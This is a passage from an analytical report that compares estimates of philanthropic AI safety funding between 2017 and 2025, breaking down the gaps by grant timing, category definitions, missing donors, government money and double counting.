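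Adding more funds to a total can count some money twice. For example, the bulletin leaves out the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn among the fund's supporters, so anyone adding the fund's $10 million would have to find out how much of it was already in the totals for those two donors.

### Private grants and public lists

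Longview, Macroscopic and AISTOF together account for $105 million of the 2025 sum, almost as much as McAleese counted for the whole field in 2024. Hardly any of that $105 million appears in a public list of grants. Self-reported totals are the only practical way to include this money, because some of it is deliberately kept private. Longview, for example, spends some of its private funds on confidential projects.

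The bulletin can't do the same for Coefficient Giving, because the compiler used its public lists and doesn't know how much it gave privately. In the November version, about four fifths of the 2025 total comes from published grant lists or the funders' own grant databases, so that total has many of the same gaps as a count like McAleese's. The 2026 column depends much more on statements and plans, so it can reflect a sudden increase in giving months before the grants appear in a database.

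Readers can't check a single total for scope or overlap as they can a list of recipients. SFF names its recipients, so someone could work out that 86 percent of its money went to AI. Outsiders can't do the same for Longview's $60 million, or subtract any grants it recommended that another funder also reported.

Totals based on grant lists can change after publication, and one organisation's records can disagree. In the second half of September 2026, Coefficient Giving's published 2025 total for GCR Opportunities fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because it had changed the dates or categories of some grants. The LTFF's public database lists 700 grants since the fund began, while another record from the same organisation lists 823, with a total value $4.9 million higher.

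Sorting grants by recipient can also misrepresent what the money was for. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures now invest in some AI and biosecurity companies, and by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to avoid a financial stake in companies their policy work might affect. Someone using this method could count an investment in AI safety as a gift to fight malaria.

Totals built from plans may include money that never arrives. The Navigation Fund, entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. The bulletin's compiler found no sign that this had happened, left the fund out of both columns, and noted that the announcement had disappeared from the fund's website.

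## Where the estimates agree and where the gaps come from

Growth in funding can't explain a gap between two estimates for the same year, so these gaps show most clearly how the choice of method affects an estimate. There are two published estimates for each of 2017, 2019 and 2020, one from the grant series behind McAleese's chart and the other from someone who used a different method.

### Two estimates of one year

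The table breaks down each gap by cause, in millions of dollars. The amounts are the author's own calculations, and a minus sign marks a cause that narrows the gap.

| | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant series | 43.2 | 63.8 | 19.6 |
| Other estimate | 9.1 (Farquhar) | 40 (Todd) | 50 (Hilton) |
| Gap | 34.1 | 23.8 | 30.4 |
| Timing of multi-year grants | 22.5 | 26.7 | 11.0 |
| How much of OpenAI's grant counts | 7.9 | none | none |
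| Donors outside the series | not known | −10.0 | 10.0 |
| Unexplained | 3.7 | 7.1 | 9.4 |

For 2017, most of the gap comes from the awards to OpenAI and MIRI, which the series counts in full. Spreading both over their three years removes $22.5 million and leaves $20.7 million. Nearly half of what remains is OpenAI's first $10 million. The series includes all of that money, while Farquhar counted only the cost of safety researchers at companies. The combined 2017 budget for all the company teams was $2.1 million, and using that figure instead of $10 million removes another $7.9 million. Farquhar also published in February, a month before Open Philanthropy recommended the OpenAI grant, so the forecast could not have included it.

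That leaves $3.7 million, which might be grants Open Philanthropy made later in the year. The true remainder is probably larger, because Farquhar's figure includes money from private donors that the series lacks, and removing it would widen the gap.

Averaging McAleese's series over three years, as Todd did, and adding $10 million for other donors gives $47.1 million for 2019, which is $7.1 million more than Todd's figure of $40 million. Spreading the five largest multi-year grants over their terms instead gives $31.1 million for 2019, and adding the same $10 million brings the total to $41.1 million, within 3 percent of Todd's figure. The close match is partly luck, because the $10 million is only a proportional share of Todd's guess. Still, $40 million is probably the best supported of the early totals.

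The 2020 gap is in the opposite direction. Adding CSET's instalment for that year and $10 million from other donors brings the series to $40.6 million. The remaining $9.4 million gap could be due to growth in other donors' giving, or just rounding.

Ord's range for 2020, $10 million to $50 million, includes all of these figures, but a range that wide would have included almost any count.

These adjustments reduce the ratio of the larger estimate to the smaller from 4.7 to about 1.4 for 2017, from 1.6 to about 1.0–1.2 for 2019, and from 2.6 to about 1.2 for 2020. People who estimated the same year therefore agreed much more closely than their headline totals suggest.

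### From $111.2 million to $541 million

The largest jump in the record is from McAleese's total for 2024 to the sum of the entries in the funders' digest for 2025, which is 4.9 times as large. Different people made the two counts, one year apart. The following breakdown of the difference is this report's own calculation, in millions of dollars. It uses the summer version of the digest and leaves out the entries whose year was unclear.

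| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's total for 2024 | | 111.2 |
| Open Philanthropy and SFF rise from 76.8 to 435 | +358.2 | 469.4 |
| Longview, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences come in | +100.0 | 569.4 |
| National Science Foundation, industry funds, Future of Life Institute and "Other" drop out | −28.9 | 540.5 |
| Manifund grows from 1.5 to 6 | +4.5 | 545.0 |
| The LTFF's 2024 amount comes out | −4.0 | 541.0 |

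Some of these steps reflect changes in giving, and others only changes in which funders are counted. Longview's $60 million for 2025 includes both. The employee who reported that figure also wrote that it was more than twice the 2024 amount, so Longview moved less than $30 million in 2024. McAleese's decision to leave Longview out accounts for at most that much of the step, and the other $30 million or more is growth. Schmidt Sciences presented its $10 million programme as new, so that row is growth too. Macroscopic's $30 million can't be divided this way without a figure for 2024.

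The rows that drop out probably do so for different reasons. The National Science Foundation accounts for $10 million of the $28.9 million, and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, a programme for outside researchers announced in December 2023, account for $9.9 million. Both were fixed sums that had probably run out. The AI Safety Fund, which accounts for $3 million, was still making grants in 2025. There is no sign that the Future of Life Institute stopped either, so its $5 million probably drops out only because the digest's compiler chose other funders.

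McAleese's total is also not purely philanthropic, because these rows include $22.9 million from a government agency and company programmes, although some foundations also support the AI Safety Fund. Without the $22.9 million, the 2024 total is $88.3 million, and the increase to 2025 is sixfold.

SFF rises from $13.2 million in 2024 to $35 million in 2025, but McAleese counted only the AI grants out of $19.86 million, while the digest's compiler counted all of SFF's grants. About $30 million of the 2025 money went to AI. On that basis, SFF's AI giving grew by $16.8 million, and the other $5 million of the increase comes from including non-AI grants. Even the AI figures aren't fully comparable, because McAleese classed 66 percent of SFF's 2024 grants as AI, while whoever sorted the 2025 grants classed 86 percent as AI. If 86 percent were right for both years, the growth would be $13 million.

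Removing the LTFF's $4 million slightly overstates its decline. The compiler later put its 2025 giving at $1.2 million.

### How much of Coefficient Giving's rise is growth

Coefficient Giving's row rises from $63.6 million to $400 million. This $336.4 million difference is 78 percent of the total increase, so explaining the increase depends mostly on what happened inside this one funder.

Its own figures give a series with a constant definition. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Combining these with the two outside counts splits the rise into three amounts:

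$400 million − $63.6 million = ($351 million − $168 million) + ($168 million − $63.6 million) + ($400 million − $351 million)

$336.4 million = $183 million + $104.4 million + $49 million

Of the rise, $183 million, or 54 percent, is growth. The other 46 percent comes from counting more in 2025 than McAleese counted in 2024. Of this, $104.4 million is money that the foundation counted for 2024 and McAleese did not. The remaining $49 million is the net difference between the digest's entry for 2025 and the foundation's lower figure, presumably because the public lists include policy and other work outside the foundation's description.

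McAleese's count missed so much partly because grants are published late. In October 2024, someone sorted Open Philanthropy's database by type and found $28 million of technical grants for that year. Coefficient Giving later put the technical team's giving for the full year at $46 million, so the October list held about 61 percent of it. A publication delay of about three months would explain the gap, but so would a busy autumn of grantmaking. If McAleese's January count missed a quarter of the year's grants, the complete figure would have been about $85 million, or $21 million more.

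Open Philanthropy's grants database generally leaves out funding that the organisation advises on behalf of donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. Those donors supplied about 15 percent of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. The same share of the $168 million would be about $25 million, but that estimate is shaky because the 15 percent covers all causes and includes a large pooled fund against lead poisoning.

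Anyone who adds up the public list will tend to undercount right-of-center AI policy advocacy. A member of the foundation's AI governance team wrote on the EA Forum that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of this work, and that the team regularly recommended such work to other donors. The gap may also be growing, since the outside money that Coefficient Giving directed more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million across all causes.

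Taking $21 million and $25 million from the $104.4 million leaves about $58 million, most of which is probably a difference in category.

The split between growth and counting also depends on the order in which you make the changes, because the same growth rate produces more dollars when you apply it to a wider category. If the grants McAleese counted had grown at the same rate as the foundation's portfolio, 2.09 times, they would have reached $133 million in 2025. Growth would then explain $69 million of the rise, and everything added afterwards would explain $267 million. Both calculations are correct, and $183 million seems the better figure for growth only because the foundation measured both years itself.

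Growth rates also depend on whether an estimate counts only technical research or the whole portfolio. The technical team's giving rose from $46 million to $157 million, a factor of 3.4. The rest of the portfolio, mainly security and fieldbuilding, rose from $122 million to $194 million, a factor of 1.6, so the portfolio as a whole doubled.

### What the two funds contain

The digest's compiler added up the grants of two Coefficient Giving funds, and they differ in how closely they match what McAleese counted.

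Navigating Transformative AI corresponds roughly to Open Philanthropy's old focus area, "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". The Longterm Wiki, an online reference that reproduces the foundation's grant records, files research and policy groups under Navigating Transformative AI. Its *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* lists a grant of $28.7 million over three years to a research nonprofit, and its *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* lists one of $11.5 million over two years to a think tank. A count using the 2024 rule would have included both grants.

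The other fund covers work that falls between AI and biosecurity. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* lists academic research, career support and fieldbuilding, including projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement. The fund's listed team is the program director for capacity building. In 2024 Open Philanthropy ran capacity building as a separate programme from its AI focus area, so a count of the focus area alone would leave out capacity building.

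Two grants to ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains AI safety researchers, illustrate the effect of that exclusion. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $2.4 million in May 2024, and its *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $3.4 million in June. Both grants came under capacity building. Together they equal 9 percent of the $63.6 million that McAleese counted for Open Philanthropy that year.

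The amounts were much larger in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* lists $23.6 million over two years, although the entry failed the wiki's own source check. The wiki's *ERA* lists $2.3 million for research fellowships, and its *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* lists $1.0 million for training engineers. All three grants are labeled capacity building, and they add up to $27 million, a third of the roughly $85 million that the fund gave in 2025. BlueDot's $25.6 million probably belongs there too, because Open Philanthropy described its support for BlueDot under capacity building. Including it raises the share to 62 percent.

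Most of this fund's 2025 money probably went to training people for AI safety work, so the compiler's decision to count the full amount is reasonable. But some of the rest may have gone to biosecurity or the wider effective altruism movement.

The labels don't reliably show what a grant pays for. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* says that the programme isn't mainly for direct work, but that Open Philanthropy expects many grants to combine direct work with capacity building. The list in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* includes $140,382 for AI safety bootcamps, $461,069 for a training organisation with a policy fellowship, and $660,000 for research expenses at MATS. Grants to one organisation can therefore fall under both labels.

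Grant labels also change after the award. When Open Philanthropy recommended $2.6 million for MATS in November 2023, it placed the grants within its AI focus area. The copy in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* still includes that statement, but the grants' label is now capacity building. Repeating McAleese's 2023 count today with the same rule and database could give a different total.

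Leaving out the whole Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund would lower the 2025 entry from $400 million to about $315 million, and the rise since 2024 from $336 million to $251 million. The $251 million is an upper limit for growth because McAleese's count almost certainly missed some funding, which would account for part of the rise.

Multi-year grants complicate this comparison too, though less than in 2019. The awards to FAR.AI, MATS, the think tank and BlueDot add $89.4 million to the 2025 figure but pay for only about $36 million of work a year. The other $54 million is 10 percent of the digest's total. Some of the 2024 grants also ran for several years, so subtracting the $54 million from the increase would require adjusting 2024 as well.

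### How wide the category should be

Most people would include a grant for alignment research in the total and exclude one for malaria nets. They disagree about whether to include funding for the people and institutions around the research, which amounts to a lot of money.

An Open Philanthropy employee, commenting on a newspaper article about student groups the organization funded, wrote that "nearly half a billion dollars" accurately described its spending on AI over eight years, if you think of effective altruism and existential risk work as partly about AI. McAleese, using the AI focus area, found $307 million up to mid-2023 and $336 million by January 2024.

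The gap is therefore between $164 million and $193 million, or slightly less, since the larger figure was "nearly" half a billion. The funder is the same and the years almost match, so the category boundary explains nearly all of the gap. Student groups and courses explain little, because the employee put them at under 5 percent of the spending, or less than $25 million. If the half billion included half of the broader community and existential risk grants, those grants would total between $330 million and $390 million, about as much as the AI grants. The wider figure also makes AI look like a higher priority for the foundation, raising its share of the $2.8 billion given by McAleese's reckoning from 12 percent to 18 percent.

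The case for a narrow total is that it includes only money whose purpose is clear. Support for the effective altruism movement also helps biosecurity and other causes, and nobody has published how much of each grant should count towards AI. Counting all of it overstates AI giving, and counting a fraction requires a guess.

One reader of McAleese's overview would call the whole field "AI risk mitigation" and keep "AI safety" for technical research and the education, outreach and grantmaking that support it. This narrower definition of AI safety would exclude governance research, information security, protest movements and public policy.

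Applied to real grants, this rule would include MATS, which McAleese's focus-area rule leaves out for 2024, and exclude CSET, which McAleese counts. In the same comment, the reader suggested that many people outside the leading companies might do more good through the other activities, so the reader was not arguing for more research money. The objection to the label is a good one, and a headline total that includes think tanks would be clearer with a note that it does. But the objection is not a reason to leave think tanks out of a count of money spent on reducing risk.

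One argument for a wide boundary, which includes spending on training, is that training programs supply the field with researchers. Coefficient Giving noted that MATS reports more than 80 percent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. A total that excludes training therefore leaves out part of the cost of doing the research.

Policy work can also reduce a catastrophic risk without being labelled as part of the field. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives an example from the breakup of the Soviet Union, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. Its report helped persuade American senators to pay for dismantling former Soviet weapons, and by 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. A tally of nuclear safety research would have missed the original grant. Open Philanthropy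 similarly funds work on immediate AI policy problems if it expects that work to improve the outcome of much more powerful AI, whether or not the recipient cares about that outcome.

The scholars Campos and Schiff also use a wide definition in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, including all the actors and organisations that try to reduce extreme AI risks through private philanthropy. They distinguish this group from AI ethics, which focuses more on bias, transparency and inequality, but warn that the two share many concerns and that any such description oversimplifies.

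That overlap makes it unclear where a wide boundary should stop. A commenter on McAleese's overview suggested that research on mass unemployment, autonomous weapons or political deepfakes could reduce the chance of war and instability, and so of catastrophe. The Open Philanthropy employee also said that biased algorithms and much worse failures both come partly from the difficulty of making systems behave as their designers intend. McAleese replied to the commenter that nearer-term problems are more visible and therefore probably less neglected. That may be a good reason to donate elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the work has no effect on catastrophic risk.

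Counting only grants that have a good effect would be harder still, because nobody knows which ones do. Another commenter argued that some technical safety research, such as interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs), could make catastrophe more likely, because steerable AI is more useful and companies will build more of it. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that in policy, too, it often could not tell whether reaching a goal would help or harm. The donor's purpose is a less ambitious test, but a compiler can usually find it in the grant description.

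Four grants show how much the rule matters:

| Grant | Technical research only | Research and its support | Open Philanthropy's AI focus area | All work meant to reduce AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2019, $55 million | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| MATS, 2025, $23.6 million | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| FAR.AI, 2025, $28.7 million | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2025, $11.5 million | No | No | Yes | Yes |
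| Total | At most $28.7 million | At most $52.3 million | $95.2 million | $118.8 million |

The widest total is at least four times the narrowest. FAR.AI is marked "partly" because its grant also funds a governance team and a fellowship programme.

Mixed grants like this one are common. Open Philanthropy once published guesses of the share of each grant that had supported AI governance, using three bands. It put the CSET grant above 90 percent, its grants to 80,000 Hours below 35 percent, and the $30 million grant to OpenAI in between. Governance could therefore have accounted for anything from $10.5 million to $27 million of the OpenAI grant, a range of $16.5 million, which is more than the series shows for 2016 and 2018 combined. The foundation stressed that the guesses played no official role in its budgeting.

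A yearly total seems more useful when it defines safety funding broadly and includes a breakdown. Readers who want only research can then subtract the rest, but they can't work out from a narrow total what was left out.

### What government money does to the $1 billion

The $1 billion in the 80,000 Hours guide covers government as well as grant funding, while the digest's $541 million covers only the funders it lists. The amounts that McAleese and readers of the overview listed don't support the conclusion that governments supply the $459 million difference.

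Government commitments include £100 million for the British taskforce, £117 million for doctoral training in AI, £31 million for a university consortium on responsible AI and £8.5 million for research grants on AI safety. At $1.25 to the pound, these come to about $321 million. The National Science Foundation's programme adds $15 million after subtracting Open Philanthropy's share. Even if all of this money were counted in a single year, the total would be $877 million. That would be far too high, because the doctoral money pays for four-year studentships in subjects that include health and agriculture, and the other sums also cover more than one year.

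A stricter version counts only the taskforce's funding spread over two or three years, the £8.5 million, and one year of the American programme. These add up to $60 million to $81 million and would raise the digest's total to roughly $600 million to $620 million. This version mixes money from different years and omits later government budgets, so the real government share could be much higher.

The guide covers only alignment and control, so adjusting the digest's total to match would mean removing much of its policy and community work as well as adding the government money. The first adjustment would lower the total and the second would raise it. Nobody has published enough detail to say which is larger.

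The guide's figure and the digest's may not conflict. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between $100 million and $1 billion is about $316 million, so an estimate of $541 million rounds to $1 billion, while McAleese's $111.2 million rounds to $100 million. The guide's $1 billion therefore agrees with the digest as an order of magnitude, with or without government money. The two disagree only if someone reads the $1 billion as an exact amount or as the amount philanthropists gave.

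### The causes in order of size

Part of the gap comes from actual changes in giving. These include increases of $183 million at Coefficient Giving, $16.8 million at SFF, about $30 million at Longview, $10 million at Schmidt Sciences and $4.5 million at Manifund, partly offset by a $22.7 million decrease from programmes that ended and the LTFF's decline.

| Cause of the rise from 2024 to 2025 | Amount | Share |
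|---|---|---|
| Changes in giving | $222 million | 52% |
| Wider category and fuller records | $158 million | 37% |
| Macroscopic, which can't be divided | $30 million | 7% |
| Different list of funders | $20 million | 5% |
| Total | $430 million | 100% |

Growth explains the largest part of the gap, but that ranking depends on the order of the calculation. If you apply the growth rate to McAleese's narrower count before widening the category, the part due to growth falls to $108 million and the part due to the wider category rises to $272 million. Late and unlisted grants may also account for about $46 million of the wider category's row. Counting them with different funders, since both are missing sources, would leave the wider category at about $112 million and put missing sources at $66 million.

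When estimates are for years far apart, growth in funding explains most of the difference, whichever method is used. Spreading the large grants across years gives $20.7 million for 2017, and the digest's figure for 2025 is 26 times that. Estimates for the same year differ by less than a factor of five.

Apart from growth, the causes of the gaps rank differently in different periods. Timing was the largest in all three same-year comparisons, though in 2020 donors missing from the series mattered almost as much. By 2025 the category boundary had become more important, because Coefficient Giving was spending large sums on training and fieldbuilding, which one compiler counted and another did not. The boundary had its greatest effect in the comparison of $336 million with half a billion, where it explains nearly all of the difference.

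Missing donors are usually the next largest cause of the gaps. They could matter more if private giving keeps growing, because neither Longview nor Macroscopic publishes a full list of grants. Extrapolation hardly affects estimates for completed years, but it matters for the current year and for the $1 billion figure, where the choice of an upper estimate may have a larger effect than any other cause.

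Double counting ranks last among the causes of the gap between each pair of estimates. In McAleese's 2024 total, Open Philanthropy's share of the National Science Foundation programme was worth about $2.5 million a year, so at most 2 percent of the total appears twice for that reason. The risk is greater when someone combines funders' lists with recipients' announcements. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and CSET among the nonprofit's supporters in 2025. Adding that $30 million to the digest would count Coefficient Giving's $28.7 million twice. Because CSET has received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy, some of what it passed on to FAR.AI may also have been counted in an earlier year's total.
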